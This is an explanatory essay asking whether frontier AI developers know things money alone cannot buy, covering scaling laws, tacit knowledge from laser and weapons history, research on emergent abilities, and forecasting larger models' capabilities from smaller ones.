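# Whether frontier AI developers know things that money alone cannot buy

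## What developers could know that others do not

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence system at or near the highest capability of its day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train nearly all such models and are called frontier developers. Training takes very large sums, much of it spent on specialised chips, so capital alone might explain why so few companies do it. But the developers also have a reputation for understanding the technology better than anyone else. If that reputation is deserved, they have an epistemic advantage, meaning knowledge, skill or access to evidence that others lack and that equal funding would not quickly supply. Whether they have one matters in practical disputes, such as how far a government should rely on a developer's own account of what its models can do.

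### How a frontier model is made

Most frontier models are large language models, programs that read and produce text and now also images, sound and computer code. Each is a neural network, a very long sequence of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand.

In pretraining, the developer gathers an enormous body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns probabilities to what comes next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. The average error, called the loss, falls a long way over trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any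 text, but it does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer makes the model usable by training it further with examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The developer can then compare the model with others on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

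*The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (Raffel, 2025) describes this work as divided among semi-isolated teams. One chooses the network's design and the training method, one cleans and filters the pretraining text, another does the post-training, and engineers keep the chips in use. Raffel doubts that the work divides so neatly, since the right way to filter the text may depend on what post-training is meant to bring out later. If he is right, some of the know-how is about fitting the teams' choices together, and a newcomer would gain less than it expected from hiring one excellent specialist.

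Developers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that it takes. For a standard network this is about

c = 6 × p × d

where p is the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens. The six arises because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the network processes a token, and in roughly four more when the algorithm works out the correction. A model of 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. No developer can afford many attempts at full size, so it trains a large number of small models first and tries to infer from them how to set up the big one.

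The main tool for that inference is the scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to size and data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give its most common form:

loss = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

The first term, ε, is the loss that would remain even if the model were arbitrarily large and trained on unlimited text, because text is never fully predictable. The terms ζ/p^ι and η/d^κ are the extra losses from the model's limited size and from limited text, respectively. The constants ζ and η scale these two losses, and the exponents ι and κ determine how fast they shrink as p and d grow. Since compute is proportional to p times d, a bigger model leaves less of a fixed compute budget for training on more text. At the best split, the loss above ε is proportional to c^(−ικ/(ι+κ)). If both exponents were 0.3, for example, that power would be −0.15, and ten times the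 compute would remove about 29 per cent of the loss above ε.

Getting the formula wrong is expensive. Two influential studies disagreed about whether parameters should grow much faster than data, as the 2020 study concluded, or at the same rate, as the 2022 study did. Lourie and colleagues recount that early language models were under-trained as a result. Their developers had the money but spent it badly because they lacked a fact that was later published for anyone to use.

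A less visible kind of know-how concerns hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training starts, such as how far each correction moves the parameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, no law was visible. With 16, the points were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. A competent engineer who stopped at 16 could easily have concluded that small models are useless for prediction, and many researchers did conclude something like that. The smallest of these models train in under an hour on one chip, so the engineer's obstacle would have been not knowing how wide the search had to be.

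### Five kinds of knowledge

"Understanding AI better" can mean at least five different things, and a developer may be well ahead in one and no further along than an academic group in another.

A developer may know which text to keep for training, which settings to use, and which clever ideas from the literature fail at scale. Comparing models of the same date and training compute can help show whether such knowledge matters, because if one is much better, something other than compute made the difference. The record of rich companies that started late is also relevant evidence.

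A developer may also know what its next model will be able to do. The natural test is to compare a forecast it wrote down before the training run with an outsider's forecast from public data, scoring both afterwards. Abilities are harder to predict than loss. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39 per cent of tasks improved reliably with scale.

Researchers can forecast capabilities well without knowing why the forecast holds. To learn why capabilities appear, including emergent ones that smaller models seemed to lack entirely, they need controlled experiments in which they change one thing about the data or the network and see whether an ability appears or disappears. University groups can run many of these experiments on small models. A developer's advantage, if any, would come from being able to repeat them on large models and to inspect the saved intermediate stages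 of its own large training runs.

Knowledge of how finished models behave in use depends more on access than on skill. The developer sees the conversations, the complaints and the attempts at misuse, and its staff may work with a model for months before the public does. A newcomer with no users cannot get such records at any price. An outside evaluator who got them could learn much from them without being able to train a model. Counting the problems that outside testers find and the developer missed, and those that the developer finds and the testers missed, would help to settle how large this advantage is.

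Finally, a developer may know how to make its models safe. Skill at training does not guarantee this knowledge, and evidence of it is harder to find, since a model that passes every safety test may still fail in a situation that no test covered. Records of incidents and of how well safeguards withstand attacks by outsiders are better evidence than a developer's confidence.

### The equal-funds test

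We can separate such knowledge from access to capital by asking which of the five a newcomer would lack, and for how long, if today it received the same money and chips as a frontier developer. If the newcomer could match the developer's next model as soon as its machines were running, the developer's only advantage was capital. A lag of, say, two years would mean that the developer knew something the newcomer did not, and the length of the lag would be a rough measure of how much.

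Money also buys staff, data and experiments. Lourie and colleagues note that experiments, not the final training run, make up most of the cost of developing a model. Much of what a developer knows therefore comes from its trial runs, and a newcomer with the same budget can repeat them or hire people who remember the results. So a developer may have a real advantage that a newcomer could still buy, given time.

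It is therefore more useful to estimate how long a newcomer would need to learn what the leader knows than to answer yes or no, and to compare that time with how fast the field is moving. A year's delay hardly matters if the leader stops learning, but otherwise the newcomer has to learn faster than the leader to catch up. It may well do so, since it can skip the leader's mistakes. Hiring can work very well for one newcomer, but experienced people are few, and ten newcomers cannot all employ the same ones.

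The reason for the delay also matters. A company may have chosen not to publish a setting or a list of data sources, in which case one leak ends its advantage. Other knowledge would stay scarce even if the company published everything it could write down. Researchers studied this second kind of knowledge long before language models existed.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) began from "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and can ride just as well with a false theory of it. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still not recognise it at the bedside. People do teach skills, but Polanyi argued that instruction works only to the extent that the pupil makes an intelligent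 effort to carry it out, and that the pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not say. He accepted that analysis can identify parts of a skill, but held that practising the parts does not teach someone to coordinate them.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how physicists in seven British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. Collins found nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone from it.

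The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, so money was not the obstacle, and a person who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Part of the trouble was reticence. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and some physicists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The builders themselves also did not know what mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor. Anyone working from the circuit diagram put it on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long, and the laser failed. People who had seen a working laser copied the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

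Laboratories also laboured over details that did not matter. One group could not machine its electrodes to the precise curves that the source laboratory had specified, while an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success. Collins estimates that talking to each other would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. This case is about as close as the history of science comes to the equal-funds test, and the missing knowledge caused a delay of months. Some of this knowledge can eventually be put into words. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), a study of a Russian measurement that others struggled to repeat, suggests that a small addition to experimental reports would make repetition easier.

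Nuclear weapons are a larger and less clear-cut case. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi ask whether documents are enough to build a bomb. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet physicists a detailed diagram and description of the American design. They took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years, even though it had sent scientists to Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the first bombs. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to the Los Alamos documents, but its first two tests, in 1953, both fizzled.

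MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. By the 1980s they worked with computer programs of up to a million lines, yet the staff insisted that these only approximated reality and that experienced judgement had to fill the gap. A new designer took about five years to become useful. One interviewee had tried to put the craft into a classified textbook but gave up.

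The case is weaker than it first looks, as MacKenzie largely concedes. Every programme except Livermore had to produce its own plutonium or uranium while it designed the weapon, so the dates do not show how long the design alone would have taken. Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. The first tests abroad all seem to have worked, and some of the designers had an interest in arguing that nuclear testing must go on. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts a counter-case in which Livermore gave three young physicists with no weapons background only unclassified sources, and they produced a design. They produced only a design, though, and the Soviet and British teams had got stuck mostly on making the bomb.

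### What this would predict for AI

On Polanyi's account, the tacit part of AI training would be recognition. When the loss jumps in the middle of a run, an engineer has to judge whether it will settle or whether the run is lost. A new company with every manual would lack this skill at first, but its staff could develop it on their own trial runs, so the advantage should shrink with practice. Collins's work on laboratories suggests that rivals would learn from technical reports what a developer had achieved but not how to repeat it, and that the most successful followers would be those who hired from the leader.

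The weapons history applies less well to AI, because so much of the craft of AI is code. MacKenzie remarks that copying a computer program is far easier than writing it. A training program contains every setting its developers chose, including those whose importance they never noticed, so nothing quite like the capacitor lead can be left out of it. If a rival with similar chips obtained a developer's code and data, it should need much less time than the original developer did, which is the opposite of what happened with the bomb. The files would not contain the judgement about which small-scale results to trust at a size nobody has yet tried. Weapons designers needed judgement for much the same reason, since full tests were rare and expensive.

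There is some direct evidence that a good deal of the supposedly tacit knowledge in machine learning can be recovered without meeting the people who have it. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent that turns a research paper into working code. The agent borrows from the code of related papers, picks up conventions that many similar projects share, and runs its own attempt, using the error messages and logs to repair it. On 40 recent papers, its code performed on average within about 10 per cent of the official code.

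However, this figure should not be applied to frontier models. Li and colleagues define tacit knowledge as the decisions that a paper leaves open but that related code and test runs can settle, so the definition excludes anything their agent could never recover. The agent could also use public code from neighbouring projects and try again when it failed. Someone trying to reproduce a frontier model would have far less code to borrow from, and each new attempt at full scale would require another training run.

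## Experiments on how new capabilities appear in a model

A company can be very good at training models and still not know why its latest one can answer questions that the previous one could not. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gave the debate about such surprises its present form. Wei, Tay and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They therefore thought that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

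### Flat scores, then a jump

Wei and colleagues collected published results and plotted benchmark scores against training compute. On some tasks, scores stayed near random guessing over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose well above it. The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic. The 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, was the first to do clearly better. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 FLOP to do the same. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with thirty to fifty times as much compute did much better.

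Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower the scale at which capabilities appear, and one such threshold had already fallen. In their plots, training on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at around 100 billion, but another group soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design.

A test called Word in Context bears more directly on what developers know. Even the largest GPT-3 could not beat chance on it when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same one-directional design and about eight times GPT-3's compute. The people who knew GPT-3 best had suggested a reasonable change, but a larger model had to be trained to show that it wasn't needed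 to beat chance.

### How harsh scoring can make a jump

The best-known reply came from Stanford. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that each token of an answer is right with probability q, and that errors are independent of each other. A scorer who gives credit only when all n tokens are right will then record

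accuracy ≈ q^n

For a ten-token answer this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily as the model improves, but someone who plots only the middle column sees a model that cannot do the task, then one that occasionally can, then one that usually can. A small test makes this picture more misleading, because if the true score is 0.1 per cent, a test of 100 questions will record zero about nine times in ten, and the researcher will conclude that the ability is absent.

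Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not really independent, but their experimental results roughly matched the formula. They asked GPT-3 models of four sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored the answers all-or-nothing, the longer ones showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was gradual, and with many more test questions even the smallest model was slightly better than chance. They also reviewed the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92 per cent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They then produced jumps in small image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

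The formula fits a much-cited example rather well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), recounts results in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the success rates per digit are about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. These rates rise fairly steadily, given that the last model was more than thirteen times the size of the one before.

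Berti and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the jump. They object that counting wrong tokens records only one error when a model gives 2724 instead of 9724, although the answer is out by 7,000. They also point out that one of the Stanford plots looks smooth partly because its vertical axis is logarithmic, and that a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent is still large. Both sides can be right, because they are asking about different things. The gradual measure, if there is one, is more useful for forecasting the next model, while people who want to use the model for sums need the whole answer to be correct.

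Schaeffer made the claim more strongly in public remarks than in the paper. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI quoted him as saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper's limitations section says that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that language models may still have real ones.

### Jumps that gentler scoring leaves in place

Wei and colleagues had already suggested that exact-match scoring might disguise gradual progress, but they called this at best an incomplete explanation because they also saw jumps on many multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a model may slowly come closer to preferring the right answer and get no credit until it does. On some tasks where LaMDA had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared when they replaced the ordinary score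 with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so that lower is better.

Du, Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University then tested this on their own models in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and ran twelve benchmarks on every copy. When they plotted scores against loss instead of size, the three models fell on the same curve. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese, every model scored no better than chance until its loss had fallen to about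 2.2, and then began to improve.

Scoring did not account for this, because on both exams the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any small amount, also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score did fall earlier, but Du and colleagues warn that a lower Brier score does not always mean a better model. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random scores 1.5 on average, and a model that spreads its confidence evenly scores 0.75. A model could therefore halve its score without getting any better at picking the correct option. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may have come from this effect.

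The loss figure of 2.2 is of little use to anyone else, because loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, and Du and colleagues kept both fixed. The general idea applies more widely, though Berti and colleagues cite a case in which two models with matching loss differed greatly in what they could do. They also describe experiments by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times, but above that share it began to learn them. The transition was sharp even when measured by loss. Developers rarely disclose the proportions of text they use, so an insider might know why such a capability appeared when an outsider might not.

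Du and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they looked for their pattern in Meta's LLaMA models, and had to read the values off published plots. Most of the points fitted the pattern, but early in training the largest model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss. They could not find out why without the model's checkpoints, though Meta's staff presumably could have checked. Meta's paper on the next version, LLaMA 2, did not include such plots.

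### Training the same model two hundred times

Another weakness of these plots is that most contain only one model of each size. Training begins from random parameters and takes the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and with a different seed the same code and data produce a different model. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites a finding that changing a single starting parameter by about one part in ten billion can alter the result as much as choosing new random values for all of them.

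Zhao, Qin and colleagues at Harvard trained small models from scratch with hundreds of random seeds (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025). In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds at each model size, and at many sizes the results formed two clusters. Some runs had learned a method that carried over to longer numbers and others had not, although runs of the same size differed only in their seed.

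As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched from failure to success at a particular size. A researcher who trained only one model per size would quite likely see that switch and conclude that the ability first becomes possible at that size. With different random seeds, the same researcher could instead see performance rise in a nearly straight line. The real minimum size in these experiments was smaller than the switch suggested. For example, when Zhao and colleagues varied only the number of layers, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the number at which most runs succeeded.

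The runs still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the model's highest loss on any one token, a measure with no cut-off between right and wrong. The account in *Mirage* therefore cannot be complete. It explains how a smooth improvement can look like a jump, but in these experiments each model either had learned the method or had not.

A particularly clear example comes from grammar, where models were trained to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules: the correct one, based on sentence structure, and a simpler one, based on word order. Zhao and colleagues then tested 80 runs on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Among models with six layers, most runs scored 100 per cent, and some scored zero because they consistently applied the word-order rule.

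Nobody can afford to train a large language model from 200 different seeds, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, erased its last attention layer and its output layer, and retrained 80 copies on news text with some MMLU questions mixed in. When the questions made up 5 per cent of the text, almost every copy of the half-billion-parameter version scored near zero. At 10 per cent, the copies split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all of them reached roughly the chance score or better. A version three times as large consistently reached that level at 10 per cent. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the chance score on MMLU is 25 per cent, so much of what the successful copies had learned was to reply with one of the letters on offer. All 80 copies also shared most of their starting parameters, unlike independent training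 runs.

If luck matters in this way, averages over many models should look smooth. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang found this in scores for several thousand open models, where the average curve had no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But those models came from many developers and differed in much more than their seeds, so averaging would have blurred any jumps even if luck didn't matter.

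Each large training run gives a frontier developer only one sample of a result that depends partly on chance. If the finished model lacks a capability, the developer cannot tell from that run alone whether the model was too small or the run was unlucky. Frontier developers may have less of an advantage over outsiders here than elsewhere, because a company that could afford to train its largest model many times would rather spend the money on a larger one. The problem may also shrink as models grow, because in the experiments the successful cluster eventually came to include most of the runs.

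### What changes inside the model

Zhao and colleagues left open what distinguishes a run that succeeds from one that fails. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, New York University, 2026) gives the most detailed answer so far, based on looking inside models before and after a capability appeared.

Their explanation depends on attention, the mechanism by which most language models combine information from different parts of a text. Predicting the next word requires identifying which earlier words matter, and components called attention heads do this. For the token that the model is processing, each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. It then passes on a blend of the information at those tokens, in proportion to the weights. The full set of weights for a text is the head's attention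 pattern. Early in training the weights are nearly equal, so the head passes on roughly an average of the information at all the earlier tokens. Later, a head may put almost all its weight on one useful token, and such a pattern is called sparse.

Baherwani and colleagues used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size was trained with ten seeds, and Pythia's developers had published 154 checkpoints from every run. In the main task, the model reads a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, and has to supply the missing number. Baherwani and colleagues counted the capability as present once the right number was the model's most probable next token, and searched the checkpoints for when this first happened.

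The point at which a model first succeeded varied a great deal from seed to seed. Some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right number stayed very low for most of training and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so the jump did not come from all-or-nothing scoring.

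At the same moment, certain attention heads went from spreading their weight almost evenly to following a clear pattern. Two of them mattered for copying. One attends to the token just before the current one, which lets the model record what each number followed. The other uses that record to find where the current number appeared before, and copies what came next. The task needs both heads, which helps explain why a model halfway to a solution still gets the answer wrong.

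Heads might change when performance jumps without causing the jump, so Baherwani and colleagues tested whether they did. They ran the last checkpoint that failed the task, but forced one head to use the attention pattern it had on the same text in the first checkpoint that succeeded. They then measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. After doing this for every head, they transplanted the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together, and the failing model immediately gained most of the missing performance. They obtained similar results when the model had to finish a word it had seen earlier, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something.

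This is strong evidence that attention was what the model lacked at that point, but weaker evidence that the capability consists only of attention. The two checkpoints were at most 1,000 training steps apart, in a run of 143,000, so the failing model already had nearly everything else in place. Baherwani and colleagues also left out heads that had only shifted weight towards the first token of the text, which is common in such models and hard to interpret. Leaving them out makes the remaining patterns look tidier. The researchers judged each capability on a single example. When they tried several examples of copying, the jumps came at different times, and the sets of influential heads overlapped by only about 23 per cent on average, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance.

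### A task with a known answer

Baherwani and colleagues invented tasks with a known correct attention pattern, because nobody can say what the correct pattern is in ordinary text. In the linear-map task, the model reads a row of 16 random bits and must produce another 16. A hidden rule ties each output bit to three input positions. The output bit is 1 if an odd number of those three input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The rule stays the same throughout training, so the model only has to find out which three positions determine each output bit.

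There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, and if a head has found only two of the right ones, the prediction is still no better than chance. Training therefore has very little signal for gradual improvement. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped, each time because the model had suddenly learned one more output bit. At one drop that the researchers examined closely, two heads had just started attending to the right positions. Models with different seeds learned the bits in a different order.

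The researchers also gave the model the correct positions by adding a bonus to its attention weights there. The long flat periods disappeared, and the model learned smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version, in which each output depended on 8 of the 16 inputs, a model without the bonus made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with it finished in under 1,000. Evidently the arithmetic was easy, and finding the right positions took nearly all the training time.

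Longer rows made the search much harder. Models could learn any such rule with 8 bits, but with 32 they almost always failed to learn one within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single input or on all of them. Length mattered even when the pattern was simple. In a second task, each cell's value depended on its neighbourhood in the previous row, and models made no progress within 10,000 steps once the rows had 512 cells. With the bonus, they started learning after about 100 steps regardless of length.

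Adding attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the right pattern soon. That would explain why larger models acquire capabilities earlier and more reliably, and why a particular small model may never acquire them.

This kind of understanding can become practical know-how. MLP-Mixer, a network design that learns a fixed way of combining positions, learned the linear map about ten times faster than the standard design, but did worse on the neighbourhood task. Brief training on artificial sequences before ordinary text also seemed to make some capabilities appear sooner, though Baherwani and colleagues make only a weak claim about this because they used just four seeds. A developer that found a reliable version of either method might save a lot of compute, and would have an obvious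 reason to keep it secret.

### Who did this work, and on what

The big companies were the first to see new capabilities emerge because they had access to the big models. Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford wanted to test PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, three of the models in the plots by Wei and colleagues, but all three were private at the time. So the researchers had to use GPT-3, which anyone could query, and scores the other developers had published.

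Explaining how new capabilities appear has been much more of a public effort. The explanations here come mostly from universities, and American public funders provided a good part of the money. The exception is Du and colleagues, who published a developer's own experiments. The equipment was often modest. Each of Zhao and colleagues' addition models trained in under six hours on a single A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, so training 200 models of one size from different random seeds took less than 1,200 chip-hours. Baherwani and colleagues could study Pythia's development because its makers had released the checkpoints, which companies do not usually do for their best models. But the original training data was no longer available, so they had to use other text for their own training runs.

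A newcomer would therefore get most of the basic understanding of emergence for free, but that understanding comes from simple tasks. Nobody has shown that the attention-pattern mechanism holds for the complex abilities of frontier models, such as writing a large program or proving a new theorem. Baherwani and colleagues call it an open question whether their findings extend to models with more than a billion parameters or to more sophisticated capabilities. Berti and colleagues write that researchers have tested only a handful of the 137 emergent abilities in a 2022 catalogue for any internal mechanism.

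Frontier developers could repeat the transplant experiment on checkpoints from their own large training runs, and some may have done so without publishing. Developers' public statements from a few years ago do not suggest that they had a general explanation. Havlík, who describes the whole field as "creation without understanding", quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying of a trained network in 2023 that "we don't understand why those mathematical operations lead to the behaviors we see". That was one company's view, and its researchers may know more now.

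## Studies of predicting a larger model from smaller ones

A developer that cannot explain why capabilities appear may still be able to forecast them. Loss is easier to forecast than benchmark scores because it is an average over an enormous number of tokens. A larger model may improve on some tokens and get worse on others, but these differences largely even out, so the forecaster does not need to predict each one. Benchmarks have far fewer questions, so chance affects their scores more. On a test of 100 questions, a model that would get half of all such questions right can easily score 45 or 55 by luck. Scores on some tasks also stay at chance until the loss has fallen a long way, so a forecaster may have nothing to extrapolate from small models.

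### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known example from a frontier developer dates from 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast the model's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any results from the run itself. It had trained smaller models by the same method, with up to 10,000 times less compute, and it fitted this curve to them:

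loss = ε + a × c^b

Here c is training compute, ε is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and b is negative. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code kept out of the training data, and reports that the curve predicted GPT-4's loss with high accuracy.

The company also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power of compute. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent counts for as much as a rise from 10 to 100 per cent, so early progress is easier to see than in an ordinary score. Before training ended, OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions. The forecasts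 were mostly close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

For these forecasts, OpenAI used only problems that every small model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. The method can therefore estimate how reliable a larger model will become at something that smaller models already do occasionally, but it cannot predict an ability that they lack. OpenAI also admitted that some capabilities remained hard to predict. It gave the example of a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models had got worse as they grew, a trend that GPT-4 reversed.

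Nobody outside OpenAI could have made either forecast, or can properly check them now. The company withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, and its plots show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

### From loss to a multiple-choice score

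Most benchmarks of the time were multiple-choice tests, and forecasters had particular trouble with them. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which the trouble begins. They ran five families of open models on a dozen benchmarks and followed the calculation that turns a model's output into a mark:

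1. The model gives the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could have written next.
2. The scorer throws away everything except the options on offer and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one.
3. The scorer takes the option with the highest probability as the model's choice, and gives one mark if it is correct and none otherwise.

At each step, the researchers measured the correlation between training compute and the result on each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions at the first step. That share fell to 40 per cent after the second step and fell further after the third. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

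A hypothetical example shows how the second step can make scores so hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the only wrong option 0.01. After rescaling, the correct answer has 67 per cent, so the model is marked correct. A larger model gives the two options 0.04 and 0.05. It is twice as likely to write the correct answer, but the rescaled probability falls to 44 per cent, so it is marked wrong. Forecasting the score requires knowing how the probabilities of both right and wrong answers will change, and scaling laws for loss contain no information about particular wrong answers.

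Switching to the Brier score did not help prediction much. This qualifies the argument in *Mirage*, where a more gradual scoring rule had made several jumps disappear. A score can change gradually and still move in a direction that nobody foresaw. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting separate laws for the incorrect options. This might be possible, but a forecaster would need every option's probability from a whole series of models. Anyone can compute these probabilities for open models, but the developer of a closed model decides who sees them.

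### How many tasks follow a simple curve

A common method is to forecast a larger model's loss and then convert it into a benchmark score, assuming that the score is linear in some simple function of the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this assumption on 46 tasks from an earlier study. It held for 18, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to judge.

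The 39 per cent figure is the share of tasks in one set of experiments whose scores lay close to a simple line, not the share of forecasts that came true. Some of the other tasks may follow a different formula. The same task could also give different results in different studies. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean law in another's, where the questions had more answer options and other details also differed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

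Even the choice of text for measuring the loss mattered. The researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a conversational question-answering test, RedPajama seemed the better training text when they measured the loss on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code. Lourie and colleagues conclude from such cases that investigators must check whether a law holds in their own setting before relying on it. An outsider cannot do that for a model whose training text is secret.

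*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports more encouraging results. In models of up to 17 billion parameters, a two-parameter law described the relationship between training budget and accuracy well, provided that the ratio of training tokens to model parameters stayed fixed. A developer can keep this ratio fixed across its own models, but someone who collects other people's models usually has to accept the ratios they were trained with.

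### Tuning the small models

Lourie, Hu and Cho had warned that their result described current practice and that better methods might improve on it. Part of the improvement turned out to come from the hyperparameters. In the 2026 study from Meta and New York University, Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of hyperparameters at each model size to get an accurate law for loss from models of up to 34 million parameters. They checked their laws on models of 67 and 134 million parameters and saved models of 268 million for the final test.

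Other choices mattered less than people in the field had thought. Researchers had argued for years about how to count a model's parameters, but six different counts all gave reasonable laws. Gradually shrinking the corrections towards the end of training cut the squared error on the test models by 98 per cent, but the researchers could recognise the law without it.

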